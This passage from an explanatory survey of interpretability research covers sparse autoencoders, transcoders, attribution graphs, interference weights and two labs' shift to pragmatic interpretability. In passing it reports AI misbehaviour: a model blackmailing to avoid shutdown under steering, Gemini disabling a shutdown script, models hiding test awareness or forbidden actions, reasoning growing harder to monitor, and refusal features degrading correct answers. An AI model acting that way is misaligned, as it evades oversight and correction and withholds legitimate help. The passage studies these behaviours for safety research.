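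The researchers used a learned feature that marks correct answers to check whether the harmful context had changed what the model represented as true. In about 93 per cent of cases, the feature was still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one. However, the attention heads that normally select the answer were often attending to the wrong option. This means the interference had occurred by that stage, rather than in a later layer that reversed a correct choice.

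That left the attention scores themselves. Normally, a query-side feature for needing a multiple-choice answer matches the key-side "correct answer" feature, and the head attends to the correct option. When the user states a harmful aim, a second pair of features competes with the first by lowering the attention score. It consists of a query-side feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" and key-side features that detect harmful phrases. "Refuse and redirect" is also active in other conversations when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. In one of the heads, the interaction between the second pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. "Refuse and redirect" had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

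If this account is right, several edits should restore the right answers. The table shows what happened.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No harmful aim | 100 |
| Harmful aim stated | 48.1 |
| "Refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93 |
| "Harm detection" strengthened on the wrong option | 81 |
| "Harm detection" weakened on the correct option | No consistent recovery |

Suppressing the refusal feature only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked as well as suppressing it everywhere, which is good evidence that the feature acts where the researchers said it did. The fourth row is also a success, though a less obvious one. The heads avoid the option that looks more harmful, so making the wrong option look harmful restores the correct choice.

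In the last row, weakening the harm signal on the correct option should have had a similar effect, but it didn't. The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm across many layers and several features, so suppressing one feature would not be enough. They also found that parts of the activations that their dictionary did not capture interacted with the refusal feature in ways they could not explain.

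Even so, this is one of the clearest cases for learned features. The feature was active on the prompts without being artificially activated, suppressing it restored an ability, and the explanation identified where the edit would work. But the researchers did not compare it with a refusal direction found by simpler means. Arditi and colleagues had shown in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) how to find such a direction by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Suppressing that direction might have restored the answers too. The dictionary was more clearly useful for suggesting what the refusal signal was interacting with.

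The researchers also did not establish where the behaviour came from. The base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful sentences. That training may have created the mechanism or extended an existing one. The researchers found signs of a similar interaction when users list medical symptoms and the model tells them to see a doctor.

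### Similar descriptions, different effects

The refusal feature's description matched its effect, but this is not true of every feature. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that seemed to represent green. The same kinds of text activated both features, and both directly promoted tokens for "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

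Their connections to other features explained the difference. The first connected to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green", and the second to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. This was a real prediction, because the feature had shown no effect on the original prompt.

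To find these connections, they used virtual weights adjusted for how features are active together on real text. They then tested whether this information helps in general. They collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which suppressing only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. The score is

$$\frac{\text{rank of the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1},$$

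so 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the best score corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4, compared with 2.8 for activating text alone and 3 for guessing. Downstream connections help only modestly, and ten groups is a very small sample. The first row may be more important, because it shows that on these deliberately difficult cases, the standard way to describe a learned feature was almost no help in predicting whether the feature mattered to the answer.

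The same team looked for features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test in which an AI assistant could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Of several candidate features, only one made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers strengthened it. It was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it, so the connections predicted the result of steering well in this case. A model that blackmailed someone without being steered might still do so through a different mechanism.

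### Prompts, averages and ordinary classifiers

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AxBench* to test whether dictionaries are better than other methods at steering and detection in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For steering, a language model rated each response on whether it included the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that mentioned the concept constantly but made no sense scored zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE features were not competitive.

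For detecting concepts, the best method was to take the difference between two averages:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept absent}).$$

A text's score is then the dot product of its activations with $v$. This method needs only a few lines of code and a set of labelled examples, while training a dictionary takes a lot of computing power.

The comparison was uneven, because SAE training uses no labels. Wu and colleagues had also chosen each SAE feature by its automatic description, which may be wrong. When they chose features using labelled examples instead, the features detected concepts much better, though still not as well as the difference between averages. Poor descriptions therefore caused much of the weak detection. But someone with enough labelled examples to choose a feature could use them to train a classifier directly.

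In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on 113 datasets, under conditions where a list of meaningful features ought to help: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE classifiers won on some datasets, but with enough datasets almost any reasonable method will win on a few. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAEs to the ordinary methods improved results when they chose the best method for each dataset without seeing the test results. They found no consistent gain. SAEs did seem to be good at exposing spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simple methods could achieve similar results there.

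Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). An ordinary classifier can rely on any accidental pattern in its training set, while one that uses only a feature for harmful intent should pick up fewer such patterns. In March 2025 the team published its results for classifiers that detect harmful requests. An ordinary linear classifier transferred almost perfectly to new kinds of data. Classifiers limited to a few SAE features could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. The team also mentions poor results for unlearning, which is the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a model.

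Absorption might explain part of this. A classifier that uses a general feature for harmful intent will miss any cases that narrower features have absorbed, as the "starts with L" feature missed "lion". The difference between averages would include whatever the harmful examples have in common, regardless of how the dictionary splits it among features.

Supporters of SAEs can fairly reply that some early steering comparisons measured how badly researchers chose features, as well as how good the features were. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguished features that describe the input from features that affect the output, and found that few did both well. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering scores improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. This agrees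 with Anthropic's two features for green. The reply doesn't help with classifiers, where a feature's effect on the output doesn't matter.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

All of these tasks begin with a concept that someone has already named, such as French text, so a researcher can collect examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that the difference between known and unknown concepts explains why some SAE results are good and others are bad. Nanda and colleagues came to a similar view. They credit SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person, with extracting a hidden goal, and with uncovering planning. In each case, researchers could have built a dataset to test the idea if they had already suspected it, but they got the idea from the SAE's dictionary.

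In the experiment by Marks, Rager and colleagues on professors and nurses, removing features by hand largely stopped their classifier from relying on gender, but training on balanced data worked even better. The features are therefore valuable mainly to people who don't have balanced data.

This argument gives dictionaries a narrower role than their developers hoped, and a newer method now competes with them even in that role. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The method has no list of features, so a description can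 express anything that words can. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those with the baseline tools.

The model that writes these descriptions can invent things, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. The essay *The pragmatic interpretability trap* also objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description. A dictionary is better in this respect, because each feature has a value and a direction that a researcher can remove.

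Another alternative is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes that shows how small changes at one point in the network affect values at another. The lens averages these matrices over many token positions to get one linear map for each layer. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in Anthropic's updates an improved version that groups similar activations, fits a separate map to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

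### Two laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's team reduced its work on SAEs in March 2025. On 1 December 2025, it announced a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team would choose problems for their importance to safety, try simple methods first, and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

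Nanda and colleagues based much of their reasoning on their own experience with SAEs. They write that they spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately a dictionary of a given sparsity reconstructed the activations. They came to doubt that this measure meant much, because although a perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, nobody could say what a slightly smaller error made possible. They also judged that near-complete reverse engineering was still far out of reach, and that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for it. They did not claim that such work was useless or should stop.

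Their main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Despite years of effort, SAEs had not produced a better direction for this purpose. Nanda (2025) used this case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for simple methods tied to concrete safety goals.

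In another case, the DeepMind team needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

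Anthropic changed direction later and emphasised different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey (2026) says the team's main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the preceding year, the team had shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research on how models think and generalise.

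One reason is that reading what models write is becoming a less dependable way to monitor them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that models have caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the model was representing when it acted. Both reasons are about urgency and would apply even if dictionaries worked well. Anthropic was still publishing new kinds of SAE in June 2026.

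Critics of the pragmatic approach think it measures the wrong thing. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability research has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever improves the score, whether or not it produces understanding. In the discussion of DeepMind's announcement, one commenter objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody can plan them backwards from an application. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true of some basic research, though they disagree among themselves about how much of it there should be. They think researchers already find such work attractive enough.

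### What a lost comparison implies

Prompting beat every other steering method in *AxBench*, but that doesn't show that prompts are the units in which a transformer computes. A prompt works through the whole network, using whatever mechanisms it has. So a method that doesn't describe a model's parts can still steer it better than one that describes them correctly. The comparison is also complicated by labels, which teach a classifier to detect the concept its users have in mind. An SAE is trained without them and might find a slightly different variable that the model actually uses.

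The methods that beat SAEs also support part of the case for features. A difference between average activations and the weight vector of a linear classifier are both directions in activation space, so the success of these methods fits the idea that many concepts correspond to directions. The comparisons count against the claim that SAE training finds those directions better than any other method.

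The failure of DeepMind's prediction about unfamiliar data was one of the more serious defeats. The prediction followed from the idea that the dictionary contained clean versions of the model's concepts. Either the SAE had not captured the relevant variable in a few units, or the model had no such variable. Both possibilities are bad for someone who wants to read harmful intent from a short list of features, but only the first is a fault of the dictionary.

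A fairer test of units would measure how well they predict the effects of edits. Researchers could select active features at random and write down what suppressing each one should do to the answer, including the many cases where it should do nothing. They would keep the edits close to natural sizes and score the predictions on new prompts. They could then repeat the procedure with neurons, pieces of the weights, differences between averages and random directions of the same length. Anthropic's ten groups are a small version of this test, but its researchers selected them because one feature in each was known to work. If learned features gave clearly the most accurate predictions, it would matter little for the theory that they perform worse than prompting.

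Researchers need a separate test of whether dictionaries help with discovery. Anthropic researchers have trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. Organisers could run many such exercises, giving some teams a dictionary, others natural language autoencoders, and others only conversations with the model, with equal time and computing power for each team. If the teams with dictionaries did not find hidden goals more often, training dictionaries for this purpose would be hard to justify.

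## Do feature circuits show the steps the model takes?

The arrows in a feature circuit mean that the model computes one feature from another in a particular order, which is a stronger claim than that the features affect the answer. But most feature circuits come from transcoders, so they describe a substitute for the model's MLP layers. The substitute might reach the right outputs through different steps. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the model's steps as well as its output. This is stricter than the faithfulness that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small, which was how well their circuit did the task.

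The problem is more serious for transcoders than for SAEs. A transcoder imitates the model's computation, so it can misstate how the model computes something, whereas a poor set of SAE features only makes the model harder to understand. Olah (2025) admits in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that he did not at first appreciate how radical the change from SAEs to transcoders was.

Transcoders have a safeguard against using a different method from the model, because researchers train them to match the output of every MLP layer and not just the model's final answer. Olah compares this to sorting. Two programs can sort a list by different methods, but if their memory has to match after every step, they are probably using the same method. A transcoder can differ from the layer it imitates only within a single nonlinear step, but Olah's toy model shows that one step can be enough for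 it to use a different method.

### A transcoder that memorises an example

The layer in this toy model takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values, using one ReLU neuron for each number's positive values and one for its negative values. In the training data, each number is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learned almost exactly the layer's own units. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear 5 per cent of the time. The transcoder added a unit for it, which contributes

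$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. The ordinary units for the first three numbers shifted so that they were no longer active on $p$.

The sparsity penalty favours this. For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the dot product on $p$ is 3, so the new unit has an activation of 1 and writes the correct output, $p$, with one active unit instead of three. If only one or two of the first three numbers are nonzero, the dot product is at most 2 and the unit stays off, so it rarely disturbs other inputs. Olah found that such units appeared when the frequency of the example multiplied by the strength of the penalty on activity was large enough.

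The layer does nothing special with $p$. If someone lowers the first number from 1 to 0.9, the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), while the transcoder's new unit outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A circuit drawn from this transcoder would wrongly show each output depending on all three inputs. The transcoder reconstructs $p$ perfectly, so there would be no error node to indicate the mistake.

Real training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences. A language model may well memorise some of them, and then a transcoder unit for the passage would be correct. But it is hard to tell whether the model or the transcoder memorised the passage.

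Olah's proposed remedy compares the Jacobians (matrices of slopes) of the layer and the transcoder. For the first three numbers at $p$, they are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

He added a penalty for the squared difference between the two Jacobians. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would take far too much computation, but multiplying both by the same random vector and comparing the results gives an estimate with much less. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising unit, though the ordinary units for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

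Olah presented this solution as tentative. A transcoder might match the slopes using units with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active and so add little to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable if the model's features are in superposition, because a feature spread over ten neurons also brings in small slopes from whatever else those neurons represent. A good explanation should leave these slopes out.

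### Two steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders have a weaker safeguard. They too must match the output of every layer, but a feature in an early layer can supply part of the output of a much later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates what can go wrong in a small network with known weights. The network has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer makes the two comparisons:

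$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1),$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

The second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

If both pairs differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and one of $g$ and $h$ is 1, so $i$ is 1. Otherwise $i$ is 0.

There is a way to get the same answers in one step. The unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{a - b + c - d}{2} - 1\right)$$

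is 1 when the inputs are (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15 combinations. Four units of this kind cover all the cases in which both pairs differ. In a cross-layer transcoder, each can write the correct values to both layers at once.

The researchers' transcoder learned this kind of table. It used eight first-layer features, four of which corresponded to those four cases, and no second-layer features. It still reconstructed both layers perfectly. A transcoder trained separately for each layer recovered the second step.

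Sparsity favours the shortcut. When both pairs differ, a faithful account uses three active units, one for each comparison and one for the combination, while the shortcut uses one. A common form of the sparsity penalty also adds little for writing to extra layers, because it depends on the length of all a feature's output vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length 3, whereas nine separate features would have a total length of 9. The researchers suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer instead, which would remove this advantage. In an informal trial on Qwen3 models, this made little difference to how active features were distributed across the layers.

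If someone stopped the second layer from reading the first layer's results, $i$ would always be 0 in the real network, but the shortcut predicts no change. The network and the shortcut can also differ on unfamiliar inputs. For (0.75, −0.75, 0.75, −0.75), the network computes $i = 0$, but the one-step unit above gives 0.5.

A table of cases is unusually easy to learn when there are only 16 possible inputs. Language models receive far more varied inputs, so a similar table might need too many features to be worthwhile. The example proves that the wrong circuit can score better on the training objective than the right one, but not how often this happens in practice.

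### Different stories about a software licence

The evidence from real language models is preliminary. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer graphs attributed most of the output to the first two layers, whereas graphs from separate transcoders spread it fairly evenly across layers. These results are consistent with cross-layer transcoders skipping steps, but also with them doing their intended job of representing a persistent feature once, at the layer where it first appears.

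Gemma 2 2B predicted "sell" at the end of the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the graph from separate transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs worked together with features for words about selling. The cross-layer graph instead mostly connected the answer directly to early features for particular tokens, as if the model had memorised the licence.

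The verb features were also active outside that licence, in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs but in none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This suggests that the cross-layer graph left out something the model uses. However, the comparison covers only one prompt, and different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so the difference may not come entirely from the cross-layer design.

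*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applied Olah's idea of comparing Jacobians to real transcoders. A transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means that the two matrices of slopes are proportional. The two matrices in Olah's example would score 0.58. Features that closely matched single neurons scored about 0.3 on their own. The other features, which researchers had hoped would improve on neurons, together scored only about 0.05, so they explained very little of how the layer responds to small changes.

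Supporters of transcoders could attribute part of the mismatch to the blur that Olah expects from superposition. That would explain why even a good transcoder scores below 1, but not why nearly all the agreement comes from neuron-like features. In the two cross-layer transcoders the study also examined, features that wrote more strongly to later layers tended to resemble neurons less. The study treats this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but a feature that truly summarises work done by several layers would not match any single neuron either.

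### Circuit tracing on a known mechanism

Researchers can also test circuit tracing on a behaviour that others have already explained. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the task where ACDC had earlier recovered known connections. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found that certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

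Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, drew an attribution graph for this prompt and examined the most influential features. It then varied the starting year to see which final years each feature promoted. Several features did promote larger numbers, as expected, but many did not behave like the neurons that Hanna and colleagues had described:

- The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" strongly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90.
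- Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was exactly 11, which looks more like a stored case than a comparison.
- One feature promoted even numbers after odd starting years. It was also active on "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.
- A fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, which works against the task.

Goodfire concluded that the method had found relevant structure without the laborious experiments of the original study, but that the overall picture was less clean. The comparison was not quite equal, because Hanna and colleagues had selected neurons using many prompts, while Goodfire selected features using one. A feature that always promotes large numbers is helpful when the starting year is 11, so a graph for that prompt will include it even though it doesn't compare years. The analysis also added up each feature's direct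 effects on the output and ignored how features interact. The method therefore partly succeeded at finding relevant features, but the result is weak evidence that the graph shows how GPT-2 compares years.

Kantamneni and colleagues presented evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs show lookup features for particular pairs of digits. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information rather than shape. The graphs could still be correct. Olah distinguishes unfaithful explanations from needlessly complicated ones, and many narrow features could describe a curve accurately, piece by piece, although a researcher who saw only the pieces could miss the general method.

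### What error nodes and frozen attention hide

Error nodes at least show where an explanation is incomplete. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. Transcoders are likely to reconstruct unusual prompts like this one badly, and these are often the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

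Error nodes also limit how far a graph applies. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. If a word changes, the same error terms no longer make the two models match.

Transcoders can be trained to preserve the model's predictions directly, which might reduce the errors. When Lindsey and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, the divergence between the replacement's predictions and the original's fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the graphs' replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so error nodes had a little more influence. A replacement can therefore match the model's output more closely without giving a more complete account of the steps.

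Frozen attention is harder to notice because nothing in the graph marks what is missing. In the acronym prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that the word mainly affected where the model attended. They kept attention fixed during their intervention experiments, so those experiments could not have revealed this effect.

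Kamath and colleagues showed that a graph can explain more when it includes attention. Earlier graphs for the French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" ("small") connected features for "small" to features for "large" without explaining the reversal. They traced this connection to a limited set of attention heads that respond to features for opposites. When they suppressed those features, the model predicted synonyms such as "faible" instead.

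Another option is to simplify the model's attention before tracing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attended to fewer positions. Researchers then needed less than a third as many heads, and about a sixteenth as many pairs of positions within heads, to explain 90 per cent of the attribution. But the extra training may also have changed the mechanisms they wanted to study.

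### What interventions can and cannot check

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a graph may be unfaithful, but say they test hypotheses drawn from it on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) agrees that a graph explains the substitute model first, but considers this check partly independent. When researchers swapped Texas features for California ones, the original model had to produce "Sacramento" for the test to succeed. A substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that the original did not show.

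This reply is good for the specific steps that researchers have tested, but less so for whole graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. In a broader test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so even with the best scaling, the replacement model's prediction would account for only about 64 per cent of the squared size of the real change. The errors grew over later layers, and the predicted sizes of the effects became especially unreliable with larger dictionaries.

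Interventions are also better at confirming steps that a graph contains than at finding steps it lacks. In the Boolean network, changing the inputs changes the answer as both accounts predict. Only an experiment on the intermediate values would reveal the shortcut, and a researcher looking at the cross-layer circuit would have no reason to run one.

If cross-layer transcoders tend to skip steps, that bias cannot easily explain why the Dallas graph contains an intermediate step for Texas, which the swap experiment also supports. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin in the same graph is more doubtful, because skipping steps could produce such a connection.

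The most useful experiment would block the suspected step in the original model. Researchers could take prompts on which cross-layer and separate transcoders disagree about whether an intermediate feature matters, then stop later layers from reading that feature while leaving everything else as it was, much as Wang and colleagues patched single routes between heads. If the answer changed as the longer circuit predicts, the cross-layer graph would be missing a real step. If it did not, the model might not need that step, though other parts of the model might also be compensating.

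To find out how common such errors are, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on randomly chosen prompts, let attention change in response, and combine ablations adversarially, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with pieces of the weights. They could also test whether a transcoder recovers the right steps in networks with known multi-step circuits before relying on it for a model whose steps are unknown.

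## Can features be separated from the circuits that connect them?

An attribution graph explains how a model answered one prompt. Researchers who want to know how the model adds numbers in general, or whether any input could trigger a dangerous behaviour, need connections between features that hold for every input. Virtual weights seem to provide these because they do not depend on the input, but many of them have no function. When features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. Olah and colleagues call connections that exist only because of this overlap "interference weights", and think they may be the fundamental obstacle to analysing whole models.

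### Unwanted connections in the pentagon

The pentagon, with its five features in two dimensions, shows where these weights come from. The network only has to pass each feature through to its own output. A network with room for all five features would need five connections of weight 1, which in matrix form is the identity. The small network has the product of its two matrices instead:

$$W^TW = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 \\ 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 \\ -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 \\ -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 \\ 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

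Twenty of the 25 connections are unwanted, and half of those are −0.809, not much smaller in magnitude than the intended ones. Any arrangement of five features in two dimensions would have unwanted connections, because a product that passes through two dimensions has rank at most two, while the identity matrix here has rank five. For $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the squares of the unwanted weights add up to at least $n^2/m - n$. The pentagon meets this minimum exactly, with a total of 7.5. Training can therefore change which features interfere with each other, but it cannot remove the interference.

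Some unwanted weights do more harm than others. Suppose the bias is −0.309, as before, and we delete only the weight of −0.809 from feature 3 to the output for feature 1. When features 1 and 3 are both active, that output rises from 0 to 0.691, much closer to the correct value of 1. Nothing changes for any other pair of active features, so this weight only does harm.

It is less clear whether the weight of 0.309 from feature 2 to the output for feature 1 is interference. Deleting it makes the output worse when features 1 and 2 are active together, because the reading falls from 1 to 0.691. It improves the output when features 2 and 5 are active together, because a false reading of 0.309 disappears. The squared error changes by the same amount in both cases, so the weight makes no difference on average if the two pairs are equally common. If features 1 and 2 occur together more often than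 features 2 and 5, the weight is useful. Whether a connection counts as interference can therefore depend on the data as well as the network.

Attribution graphs avoid most of the problem because they include only active features. With the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a typical token involved about 55,000 pairs of active features, out of 900 trillion possible. Interference between features that never occur together does not appear in any graph, and Olah and colleagues write that this was Anthropic's main reason for studying graphs of single prompts. But if two overlapping features are both active, the edge between them still includes their interference.

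### Telling real connections from interference

In their 2025 note, Olah and colleagues treated the original toy model as a large, simple network squeezed into a small one. They trained a version with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active on 2 per cent of inputs. This version had 100 intended connections and 9,900 unwanted ones. If all the directions had length one, the unwanted weights would have a typical size of at least 0.2.

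Olah and colleagues trained a second model from a different random seed and compared each weight with its counterpart in the first. The intended weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights were unrelated. With longer training, the intended weights agreed perfectly, and the interference became more regular but still differed between the models. These results resemble Bricken and colleagues' pair of Arabic features, whose effects agreed only on Arabic tokens. The resemblance makes interference a plausible explanation for the disagreement on other tokens, but it is partly by design, since Olah and colleagues stopped training early to get a closer match.

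Nobody knows the intended connections in a language model, so researchers need another way to define interference. Olah and colleagues consider two definitions. The first is the difference between a weight's observed value and the ideal value it would have without compression. The second is based on how much deleting the weight changes the loss. These definitions can disagree. The pentagon's weights of 0.309 are pure interference by the first definition because their ideal value is zero, but they may be useful by the second. If compression shrinks an intended weight from 1 to 0.7, the interference is −0.3 by the first definition, but the weight is simply useful by the second.

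In the simple toy model, the intended weights are large enough for a cutoff on size to find them. Real models are harder. The useful and useless weights of the base64 feature in Bricken and colleagues' model covered overlapping ranges of size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this by squeezing 128 features into 16 dimensions and making the large network compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v),$$

where most entries of $A$ are zero and the rest are random numbers between 0 and 1. Only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections are then real, and some of those are tiny. The overlap did not persist when they trained the models to convergence.

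Deleting weights one at a time would identify the useful ones, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. The researchers therefore tried four cheaper scores:

- the size of the weight
- its average effect on the target feature
- the same average, with more emphasis on effects that occur when the target is strongly active
- how often the weight has any effect

A weight counted as real if deleting it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. At a given precision (the share of selected weights that are real), the scores were much better at keeping the weights that matter most to the loss than at finding every real weight. A researcher could therefore hope to recover the main connections, but not all of them.

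Another of their toy models shows why it helps to consider which features are active together. It had two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group and included very large negative values. Training puts little pressure on the model to reduce interference between features that never occur together, so some of the largest virtual weights may connect such features, and a score based on average effects is zero for these weights.

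Discarding interference weights may not be safe, though. They can still affect what the network computes, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. In the pentagon, an attacker could produce a false reading of feature 2 by activating features 1 and 3. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference when they study alignment, because a circuit that training built for some purpose should consist of real weights, but they say this claim needs serious scrutiny. A weight that never affects the loss on training text could still affect what the model does with an unusual input, so a guarantee for all inputs would have to account for it.

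### Interference in a trained transformer

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread what they believe was the first demonstration of a specific interference weight in a trained transformer. Their model was tiny, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for the MLP layer, then rewrote the model as 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits. The model has no normalisation steps, so the rewritten version matches it exactly once they add back the transcoder's error.

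When this model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", it correctly predicts "E". Of the three routes to the output, the direct route scores "Mrs" highest, the attention route "ely" and the MLP route "ATION", but "E" ranks first overall because all three give it a fairly high score. The largest virtual weight on the direct route from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

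The weight in this example connects an input token to an output token, and the vocabulary is known rather than learned, so a bad dictionary cannot explain the interference. Replacing learned features with neurons or pieces of the weights would not remove the interference, because they communicate through the same residual stream. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the components that parameter decomposition finds.

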